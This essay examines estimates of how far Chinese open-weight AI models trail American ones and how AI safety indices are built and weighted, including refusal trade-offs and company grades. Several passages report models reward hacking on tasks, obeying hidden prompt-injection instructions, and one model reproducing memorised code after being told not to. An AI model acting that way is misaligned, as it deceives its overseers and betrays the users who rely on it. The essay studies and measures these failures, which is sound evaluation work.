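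The fall in CAISI's estimate of the overall gap, from eight months to six, may not mean that the gap shrank, because CAISI had also changed its tests. It had dropped ARC-AGI-2, and with it the whole domain of abstract reasoning, and added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In its report, CAISI gave no reason for the change. DeepSeek had trailed Opus 4.6 by the most on ARC-AGI-2. Leaving that test out of the May table and weighting the remaining domains equally reduces Opus's lead from 7.7 points to 5.3.

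The two Chinese models also had similar scores. GLM-5.2 scored about seven points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on the hacking challenges, but on the other seven tests that both models took, they were within about two points of each other, which could easily be noise. Some of the apparent two-month improvement may therefore come from the new set of tests.

The July report also shows how much an outside evaluator's results depend on setup. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai had published and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it, a larger difference than DeepSeek's average lead over Opus 4.6 in mathematics. CAISI also tested the American models with some of their safeguards turned off, to measure their full capabilities. The results therefore describe the gap between the models themselves, and members of the public who use the safeguarded versions may get less help.

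In May, CAISI promised a more detailed account of its method "in the near future", but it does not appear to have published one. In a one-page appendix to the July report, CAISI adds that it fitted its trend lines only to models from OpenAI's o1 onwards and that it counts a model as frontier if it beats every earlier model from the same country. It doesn't give the weights there or explain how a formula for right and wrong answers handles PortBench, which awards partial credit. Later in July, CAISI referred readers to its earlier reports for the method.

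Britain's AI Security Institute published a separate estimate for cybersecurity the same month. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AISI, 2026) reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model released five months before it.

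The institute also tested the models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in cybersecurity even when it was released. So the institute found DeepSeek five months behind on short tasks and more than seven months behind on a long one. It treated the long-task result as weaker evidence because it had fewer long tasks, and said it had probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it had not tuned its setup for them.

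UK AISI warned against using these figures to make predictions. In June, GLM-5.2 was four months behind, matching models from February. But in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the institute had ever seen, and a four-month lag in June did not mean that open-weight models would make the same jump by August.

How Moonshot's Kimi K3 compares with the leading models depends heavily on the skill tested. *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that it ranked first on Arena.ai's test of building web interfaces and second overall on another company's leaderboard, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published six days later, found it far below the best American models at hacking. It reached step 17 of the network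 attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leaders. On ExploitBench it scored 32%, while the leaders averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It never reached the test's highest level, full control of the target, which the leaders reached on about half of the 41 tasks.

The two institutes gave no lag in months for Kimi K3. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and its overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July, with a margin of 0.9 points, and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 was large enough that this difference did not change which model ranked higher, but it might have if their scores had been closer.

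Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The government estimated the lag at about four months, according to the Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In October, Barry used Epoch AI's cybersecurity index to estimate that the same model was six to seven months behind, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

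These two estimates may agree better than they seem to. Epoch AI wrote in its newsletter of 23 October that the best open-weight model scored about the same as the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which means late March or April. If CAISI counted its four months back from GLM-5.3's release and Epoch counted from October, both found that GLM-5.3 was about as good as the best closed models of April. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that month. In their tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%.

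Estimates of the general gap diverged further in the autumn. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported on 24 October that Moonshot's new model had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Four days later, the model was 12 points behind the leader on version 5 of the index. By late November it had 47 points, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

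The same article gives a starting lag of three to six months, which Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had estimated in September. It cites an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months because the United States had restricted access to chips and American companies had made it harder to train on their models' outputs. Tom's Hardware had reduced Mozilla's range to a single figure in its headline, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

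The newest estimate, 93 days, is also among the smallest. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro took that long to reach the level of an earlier American model on the Progress Index. If the count ends with Kimi's launch on 23 October, the American model came out in late July. Measuring to the article's date instead would make the lag 135 days. EconoTimes also puts the Intelligence Index gap at 11 to 12 points, which was correct in October but no longer correct after Fable 5.2 came out in November.

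The main estimates in months were:

| Published in 2026 | Trailing model | What the estimate covers | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Reasoning | 3–6 months | DeepSeek |
| April | Open models | Cybersecurity | 5.7 months | Lyptus Research |
| May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | 8 months | CAISI |
| July | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | about 6 months | CAISI |
| July | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | about 4 months | CAISI |
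| July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months | UK AISI |
| September | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | about 4 months | CAISI, in The Straits Times |
| October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Barry |
| December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General capability | 93 days | EconoTimes |

No source in the table found that the trailing models had caught up. Estimates of the lag vary less for cybersecurity than for general capability, probably because evaluators who test hacking mean roughly the same thing by it. Policy writers who have to cover all capabilities together give wider ranges. For example, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives China's overall lag as 3 to 12 months.

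### The objections to CAISI's result

Many readers of the May evaluation distrusted its closed tests. takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), a Russian news article, reports complaints that two of the nine benchmarks are closed and that the gap is widest on those two. It gives the cyber test as an example, on which GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek 32%. The example is wrong because the held-out tests were PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The cyber test was CTF-Archive, which CAISI's July report describes as public.

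The correction weakens the complaint, because DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by the most, 39 points, on a test that outsiders can examine. But outsiders still cannot check PortBench for wrong answers or unfair tasks, and CAISI has said only that it plans to publish a detailed description. The same article reports objections to CAISI's cost comparison, in which GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model to pass the agency's filter. That filter did not affect the eight-month estimate.

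CAISI's defenders can reply that a developer cannot train a model on answers it has never seen. They have good reason to worry that Chinese open-weight models have been trained on test answers. The Straits Times describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which GLM-5.3 repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory, which the researchers had told it not to do. A test that checked only whether the answers were correct would have given them full credit.

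The May scores are weak evidence that DeepSeek had trained on public tests. It scored 74% on the public SWE-bench Verified and 44% on the private PortBench, but GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar overall strength, had nearly the same drop, from 73% to 41%. Perhaps both developers had trained on SWE-bench questions, but it is at least as likely that PortBench is harder and separates strong models from weaker ones better. In that case, PortBench is still useful, but for reasons other than its secrecy.

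The choice of domains is harder to defend. CAISI's advance commitment kept it from choosing tests based on DeepSeek's results, but it does not justify counting abstract puzzles as a fifth of general capability in May and leaving them out in July. CAISI stated the commitment in a chart caption and cited no dated record of it. The chart compares the tests in DeepSeek's report with those in CAISI's set on which DeepSeek lagged, so readers had to check the full table to learn that DeepSeek had beaten Opus 4.6 in mathematics.

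Critics also point out that CAISI belongs to a government competing with China. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the agency probably has a political agenda, and contrasts CAISI's chart, where the gap appears to widen, with the Artificial Analysis index, where it had stayed fairly constant. CAISI itself describes an American lead that is usually about eight months. A widening gap and a steady lead need not conflict, because a constant lag in months becomes a growing gap in points if the frontier speeds up.

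It is also unclear which answer the US government would want. A large gap makes American companies look good and suggests that export controls work, while a small one supports calls for tougher measures. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited the "near-frontier performance" of Chinese models as one reason for their spread through the American economy. UK AISI, which answers to a different government and used its own tests, also found DeepSeek V4 Pro well behind, by five months on short hacking tasks and more than seven months on a long one. This supports CAISI's finding that the model lags, but covers only one of the five domains. The two institutes have also worked together, so their judgements may not be fully independent.

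Concern about CAISI's independence has grown since then. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the agency, renamed in the autumn, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research by November. Two former officials said its staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. None of this shows that anyone interfered with the May evaluation, but it gives critics more reason to doubt any later evaluation the agency publishes.

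The size of the gap matters because people use it to argue about slowing down AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that many people in Washington still believed China was catching up or winning, even though evaluations had shown Chinese models behind throughout the past year. Some of them were thinking of electricity, talent or the number of people using Chinese models, none of which a capability index measures. Others told Qian that the American lead should be larger before the country slowed down, but nobody had a clear answer when Qian asked how large.

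## How safety indices are built and what they reward

The argument over slowing down also depends on whether AI models are getting safer. Safety is harder to express in one number than capability because people use the word for several qualities. A safe model might refuse harmful requests, tell the truth, resist manipulation, or keep to its instructions when it works alone. People also call a company safe if it tests its models carefully and plans for accidents.

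Capability benchmarks mostly rank models in a similar order, which is some reason to combine them into an index. The case for combining safety benchmarks is weaker, because a model can score high on one aspect of safety and low on another. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models and found three separate factors, including how strictly a model refuses and how truthful it is.

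These qualities can also conflict. A model that answers every chemistry question accurately is honest, but it may help someone make a poison. One that follows instructions faithfully is useful, but an attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in a web page. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites studies in which training a model to improve one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. It also reports that several leading models earned good ratings on the safety benchmark AILuminate under normal use, but that every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards.

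### The safetywashing test

A benchmark labelled as a safety test may actually measure capability. For example, a larger model may score higher on a test of truthfulness only because it knows more, and the company that trained it could then announce that it has become more honest. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) named this practice and proposed a way to detect it.

They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They used principal component analysis, the method behind the "Claudiness" finding, to combine these into one capabilities score per model, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark, with higher safety results always meaning a safer model. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to look less safe.

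For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low. Their results included:

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Fit with human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
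| Human supervision of AI on hard questions | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Freedom from stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Ethical conduct in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP (biosecurity) | −0.88 |

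On the two ethics benchmarks, more capable models were better at recognising what was right in everyday situations but tended to behave worse in the games.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model's confidence in every answer equals its overall accuracy, p, its Brier score is p(1 − p). A model that is right 60% of the time then scores 0.24, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model gets a better score. On MMLU, the Brier score correlated at 0.96 with accuracy, while a direct measure of calibration error correlated at only 0.20.

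Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. They recommended that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that companies claim a safety gain only when it exceeds what greater capability alone would bring.

One objection is that a quality can matter even if it improves with capability. Users are better off with a model that makes fewer false statements, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues would answer that larger models will make fewer false statements anyway, so safety researchers should concentrate on problems that making models larger does not solve. That is a good argument about what to research, but someone who only wants to know which model is safer to use today can reasonably ignore it.

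A low correlation with capability does not prove that a benchmark is good either, as the paper acknowledges, because a benchmark that gave random scores would also have a correlation near zero. A weapons-knowledge test with a correlation of −0.88 still measures mostly capability, with the sign reversed, so an index that gave it a large weight would tend to rank the weakest models as the safest. Ren and colleagues nevertheless consider such tests unlikely to encourage safetywashing, because larger models do worse on them.

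The figure of about half also depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues included GPQA because researchers had used it to study how people could supervise AI on questions they can't answer themselves. Capability indices include the same questions as a test of science. Some correlations are also imprecise because they come from only 26 models, several of which belonged to the same families. At that sample size, an observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7.

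The models behind the 2024 correlations are now old, and developers may since have changed those correlations by training against sycophancy or jailbreaks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used far more models, but they studied how safety tests relate to one another, so their factors do not replace the 2024 results. Anyone who builds a safety index today would have to repeat the calculation on current models. That includes the Center for AI Safety, where several of the *Safetywashing* researchers worked. It now publishes a Risk Index that averages six tests of hazardous behaviour, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

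### The price of a refusal

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the firm's Safety Index on 1 December. The index covers 56 models and has five components: FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA, OR-Bench-AA and AA-Safety-Adversarial. The firm adapted the first four from public tests and developed the last itself, to test whether a model's refusals withstand common jailbreaking techniques.

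The first version covers harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the abuse of children. It leaves out bias, manipulation and political preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. It also leaves out data privacy, where the right answer depends heavily on context. These exclusions make the score easier to defend, but it covers less than its name suggests.

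The firm tests proprietary models through their developers' services, and open-weight models on its own computers without separate safety filters. It wants to simulate a determined attacker, who can run an open-weight model without filters. But the ranking compares some models with their filters to others without them, so it can't show which model has learned to behave more safely.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score if only refusals counted. Artificial Analysis therefore combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, in a mean that gives more weight to refusals. How much more can decide which model leads. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 85% and answers 97%. In an ordinary weighted average, their scores are:

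| Weight on refusals | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.0 | 91.0 | B by 7 |
| 66.7% (refusals count double) | 88.7 | 89.0 | B by 0.3 |
| 67.5% | 88.9 | 88.9 | Tie |
| 75% (refusals count triple) | 91.0 | 88.0 | A by 3 |

A is 13 points ahead on refusals and 27 behind on answers, so it leads overall only when refusals have a weight above 27/40, or 67.5%. With a geometric mean, that threshold would be about 70%. The weighted average also only partly fixes the original problem, because a model that refuses everything scores 75 when refusals have a weight of 75%. With a geometric mean, it would score zero.

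The right weight depends on how common and how serious the harmful requests are. Suppose people send 10,000 requests on sensitive subjects and 100 of them are harmful. A gives 2 harmful answers and wrongly refuses 2,970 requests, while B gives 15 harmful answers and wrongly refuses 297. Choosing A prevents 13 harmful answers but adds 2,673 wrong refusals, or about 206 for each harmful answer prevented. Most people would accept that many wrong refusals to stop a biological attack, but probably not to stop a rude joke. An index that uses a single weight for all harms has to average over such cases.

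Scale AI's *Fortress*, apparently the basis of one of the five components, pairs each of its 1,010 adversarial prompts with a harmless one. Scale AI ranks models by how much harmful content they produce and prints the rate of unnecessary refusals in brackets beside it, rather than combining the two into one score. A would probably rank first, but readers would also see how often it refuses harmless prompts.

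Both rates may also be poor guides to longer conversations. Anthropic argued in a 13 November paper that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in practice, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model might refuse at first, then comply after the user rephrases the request several times.

### How often agents cheat or obey an attacker

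Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI security, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on the same day as the Safety Index. The tracker has 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Another covers indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If each scenario counts equally, always cheating in one adds four points to a model's rate, so Astra's 3.3-point lead over the two Claude models could come from a single scenario. The 46.8-point gap between the Claude models and Grok would take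 at least 12.

The models ranked differently on prompt injection. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Averaging the two tests would require deciding whether cheating on a task is worse than following an attacker's instructions. A company whose agent reads email from the public might care mostly about prompt injection.

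The number of attempts is also a choice. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, Nemotron's 94.3% would correspond to about 17% per attempt and Argon's 2.3% to about 0.16%. With 100 attempts, Argon's rate would rise to about 14%. The ranking would stay the same, but Argon could seem almost immune or fairly easy to break, depending on how many attempts the attacker makes.

Two of the models that cheat least, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, also had the highest ECI scores in November. They may cheat less because their developers trained them not to, or because they can complete the tasks without cheating. The safetywashing calculation would help distinguish these explanations, but it would need data on many more models than these news reports cover.

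### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their safety practices. In the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), experts used 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The results were on the American grade scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F nothing:

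| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | C |
| xAI | 1.17 | D |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | D− |

Letter grades hide some differences in score and exaggerate others. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same grade although their scores were 0.36 points apart, while DeepSeek and Alibaba received different grades for scores 0.04 points apart. The overall grades also hide wide variation between categories. Anthropic received an A− for information sharing but a D for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI far more capable than today's.

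A company can do well on this index without changing how its models behave. In an earlier edition, the Future of Life Institute attributed OpenAI's second place partly to the company's published whistleblowing policy, detailed account of outside testing and full answers to the institute's survey. Rewarding disclosure is sensible, because outsiders can't judge risks that a company keeps secret. But a careful company that publishes little would probably get a lower grade than an equally careful one that publishes a lot. Readers therefore can't tell from the index which company's model is less likely to cheat or help an attacker.

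### Effects on users

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) covers a much broader range of harm and was designed to measure whether models support or undermine the wellbeing of the people who use them. Its 809 metrics come from 26 benchmarks on subjects such as mental health, learning, privacy and emotional dependence. A model passes a positive metric by doing something helpful, such as encouraging a student to reason through a problem, and a negative metric by avoiding something harmful, such as discouraging the user from seeing friends.

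Researchers tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six turns, with another AI model playing a teenager or an adult. The models passed 68.7% of the positive tests but only 53.1% of the negative ones. Their pass rates also varied much more on the negative tests, from 29.8% to 68.4%.

The main results give each conversation equal weight, so a benchmark with more metrics counts for more. A Stanford list of chatbot harms supplies 109 of the 349 negative metrics, and KORA, a benchmark of risks to children, supplies another 74. Together they make up 52% of the negative score. Giving each benchmark the same weight changes the order of the leading models on avoiding harm:

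| Model | Equal weight per conversation | Equal weight per benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% | 55.9% |

Luna drops from second place to fourth. On the positive metrics, Terra led Luna by 75.1% to 74.9%, and removing either KORA or the Stanford list reversed their order. The researchers had already found that this lead was well within the margin of error. Terra kept its lead on the negative metrics no matter which single benchmark was removed.

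Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that a pass does not show that real users become healthier or more independent. Every model failed every negative test on one benchmark of whether models intrude on users' planning, and the researchers want to check the scoring instructions before attributing the failures to the models. They had 19 outside experts review a sample of conversations. The automated judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases, but the experts often disagreed with one another, especially about what counts as helping someone learn.

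### A capability index for safety work

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, measure a capability because they hope it will make AI safer. The researchers, from the safety organisation Redwood Research and from Anthropic, expect AI to do much of the work of reducing AI risk. That work often involves questions that no experiment or proof can settle, such as how to govern very powerful systems, and current training methods are weakest on such questions. The index has three components:

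| Component | What the model does | Size | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rates arguments about philosophy and AI risk, for comparison with expert ratings | 1,461 arguments | 60% |
| ACCoRD | Gives probabilities and preferences that should be logically consistent | 567 checks | 20% |
| DTBench capabilities | Answers questions on decision theory, including dealings with copies of itself | 407 questions | 20% |

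Claude Opus 5 ranked first in August, with 73.6 points out of 100 and a margin of error of 2.1. Scores had risen in roughly a straight line since late 2024. Human experts sometimes disagree about the arguments in LMCA, which makes up 60% of the index, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal model would score about 85 on it. The highest realistic score on the index is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. DTBench, which makes up another 20%, was already nearly saturated, with Claude Fable 5 answering 98% of its questions correctly.

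Cooper rated nearly all of the arguments in LMCA, so more than half of the index measures how closely a model agrees with one researcher. Other experts independently rated some of the arguments and agreed with one another more than the models agreed with them. This suggests the ratings are consistent, but the agreement could also reflect a philosophical outlook shared by people with similar backgrounds.

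The index measures something slightly different from general capability, since Fable 5, Anthropic's best model on many outside tests, was not its best on this one. But a model could excel at these arguments and still deceive its users. Ren and colleagues had criticised research that improves capability in the hope that safety will follow. Cooper and colleagues answer that these particular skills should improve early relative to dangerous ones. Testing that would require comparing growth in this index with growth in, say, hacking ability.

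### Who chose the criteria

The builders of these five indices have different stakes in the results and different safeguards:

| Index | Who chose the criteria | Possible conflict of interest | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Index | Artificial Analysis, with industry partners who named the harms of most concern | Some partners, including Nvidia and Microsoft, develop models | Four components adapted from public tests |
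| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Gray Swan, with Nvidia for 12 of the 17 benchmarks | Gray Swan also runs private tests for AI companies | Gray Swan's own funding, editorial control and a conflict-of-interest policy |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | The institute campaigns on AI risk | An independent panel of experts |
| ImpactBench | University researchers, using outside submissions and existing benchmarks | Some tested models also helped run the test | Public metrics and transcripts, and a sensitivity analysis |
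| Conceptual Reasoning Index | Redwood Research and Anthropic | Anthropic's model ranks first | Published weights and margin of error |

Nvidia's last place for prompt injection is only weak evidence that its partnership with Gray Swan did not bias the tracker, because the 12 benchmarks Nvidia and Gray Swan developed together cover other business risks. Gray Swan lists prompt injection separately.

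ImpactBench used three of the ten models it tested to help build and run the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 drafted metrics, Claude Sonnet 5 played the users and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first four places on the positive metrics. They may well deserve those places, but a model could favour answers that resemble its own. Repeating the test with a judge from another company would show how much this affects the ranking.

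None of the builders appears to have publicly registered the tests and weights before seeing any scores. Most also expect to revise them. Artificial Analysis plans to add more contested harms, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues invite new metrics, and Cooper and colleagues may adjust their weights. The current versions can still serve as commitments for models released later.

### Whether safety is keeping pace

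Suppose a safety index rises from 60 to 80 while the ECI rises from 150 to 165. Comparing the percentage gains is meaningless because the ECI has no true zero. The two scales also share no unit, so plotting them on one chart cannot show which is rising faster.

One way around this is to compare models of equal capability from different years. If a model with an ECI of 150 cheated on 30% of tasks last year, and a new model with the same ECI cheats on 12%, greater general capability is unlikely to explain the improvement. Artificial Analysis already plots its Safety Index against its Intelligence Index. But the Safety Index and the Gray Swan tracker are only days old, so measuring a trend over several years would require running their tests on older models.

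This comparison can show that developers have become better at making a given kind of model safe. It can't show that the newest models are safe enough, because they can also do more damage when a safeguard fails. For misuse, a rough estimate of the total harm is:

expected harm = number of attempts × share that succeed × harm per success

An invented example shows how a better safety score can accompany a greater danger:

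| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at misuse | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that succeed | 10% | 4% |
| Harm per success (in arbitrary units) | 1 | 3 |
| Expected harm | 100 | 240 |

The share of attempts that the model blocks rises from 90% to 96%, but the expected harm more than doubles. A safety index measures something like the second row, and a capability index gives some indication of the third. Neither measures the number of attempts, and estimates of the harm from a rare catastrophe are very uncertain. The formula still shows what people would have to agree on before they could say safety was keeping pace.

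Some safety indices report results in a unit that has meaning outside the test, such as dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to break a model's safeguards reliably. The estimate was under $300 for two of the four models tested.

The top company grade was a C+ in both December 2025 and July 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. The ECI record rose by more than 12 points between September 2025 and June 2026. What the unchanged grade means depends on whether the experts expect more of companies as their models become more powerful. If they do, it would mean that safety practices had kept up with capability. It would mean that the best company had hardly improved if the experts apply a fixed standard.

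## When a metric can settle a dispute

More testing did not end the argument over how far DeepSeek lagged, partly because the two sides had never agreed what result would count against them. A result can settle a dispute only if the people in it:

1. accept the measure as standing for the question they disagree about;
2. predict different values for it;
3. agree on the threshold and on who will judge the result;
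4. keep their other assumptions fixed when the result arrives.

Here, a metric settles a dispute if its result requires one side to give up the claim it made. The winning side may still be wrong about other things.

### Objections to the conditions

No test measures something like general capability perfectly, but the two sides of a dispute only have to accept a measure for one question, and they can narrow the question until they do. For example, people who disagree about whether an index measures capability may agree that it measures skill at repairing software. However, they risk narrowing the question to one that neither side cared about.

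Some disagreements are not mainly about facts. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises in debates about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A test score bears most directly on the factual premises. It can't show how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting in return for faster medical research.

A metric can settle a dispute only if the two sides predict different results. People can learn from a result they all predicted, but it can't favour one side. If an optimist and a pessimist about AI both expect the ECI to rise by 14 points next year, a rise of 14 points will leave both feeling confirmed.

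A threshold is always somewhat arbitrary, because a score just above it means nearly the same as one just below. To allow for this, the parties can agree on a range of results in which nobody wins. They still have to set the range before they see the results, because afterwards each side will know which changes to it would help their case.

The last condition is the hardest to defend, because tests are sometimes broken and it would be foolish to promise never to say so. Anyone who had conceded an argument because of FrontierMath scores might reasonably have wanted to reopen it after Epoch corrected the test in 2026. The parties can instead list in advance the faults that would void the test and say how they will check for each one.

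### How a failed prediction survives

A claim about an AI model predicts a test score only together with other assumptions, such as that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability. If the prediction fails, the claim or at least one of the assumptions is false, but we can't tell from the result which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a model can carry out a certain cyberattack, and 60% sure that the planned test will draw out that ability. Suppose also that these two things are independent, and that the model passes only if both are true. If h is the analyst's confidence in the model's ability and a is the confidence in the test, then after a failure:

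probability that the model is able = h(1 − a) / (1 − ha)

If an analyst is initially 90% sure that the model is capable (h = 0.9) and 60% sure of the test (a = 0.6), a failure lowers confidence in the model's ability to 78%. The analyst can rationally remain fairly sure that the model is capable, because the failure is more likely due to a faulty test. If the analyst had been 95% sure of the test, the same failure would have cut that confidence to 31%.

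Naming the assumption beforehand helps because the parties can then check it while neither side knows whom the answer will favour. The most common excuses in AI testing all have such checks:

| Excuse after the result | Check to agree on beforehand |
|---|---|
| The evaluators did not draw out the model's full ability | Both sides approve the scaffold and try it on a model known to have the ability |
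| The model had seen the questions in training | Someone writes new questions after the model's release and compares the scores |
| The answer key was wrong | An outside expert checks a random sample of questions |
| It was the wrong version of the model | The plan names the version and the effort setting |

The list will never be complete. But if someone raises a new excuse after losing, everyone can see that it is new.

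### Opponents who design the test together

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand what each possible result would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed the method early on. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project, mainly because of long discussions about method, but they thought the results were better and reported few serious conflicts.

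Participants in the collaborations rarely abandoned their theories. One said of people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." Another group found that one of its own analytical decisions had partly caused the contradiction it set out to explain. These accounts probably make collaborations look more successful than they are, because Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people and heard from nobody who had started a collaboration and failed to finish it.

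An adversarial collaboration can also end by dividing the disputed question into separate ones. *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry* (Bowes and colleagues, 2025) tested three rival hypotheses about whether political ideology is associated with a reluctance to update beliefs on evidence. After two preregistered studies with 6,181 people, Bowes and colleagues concluded that the answer depends on the question.

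### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate consortium ran an adversarial collaboration to compare two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain amplifies it and broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. In integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and it is located mainly at the back of the brain.

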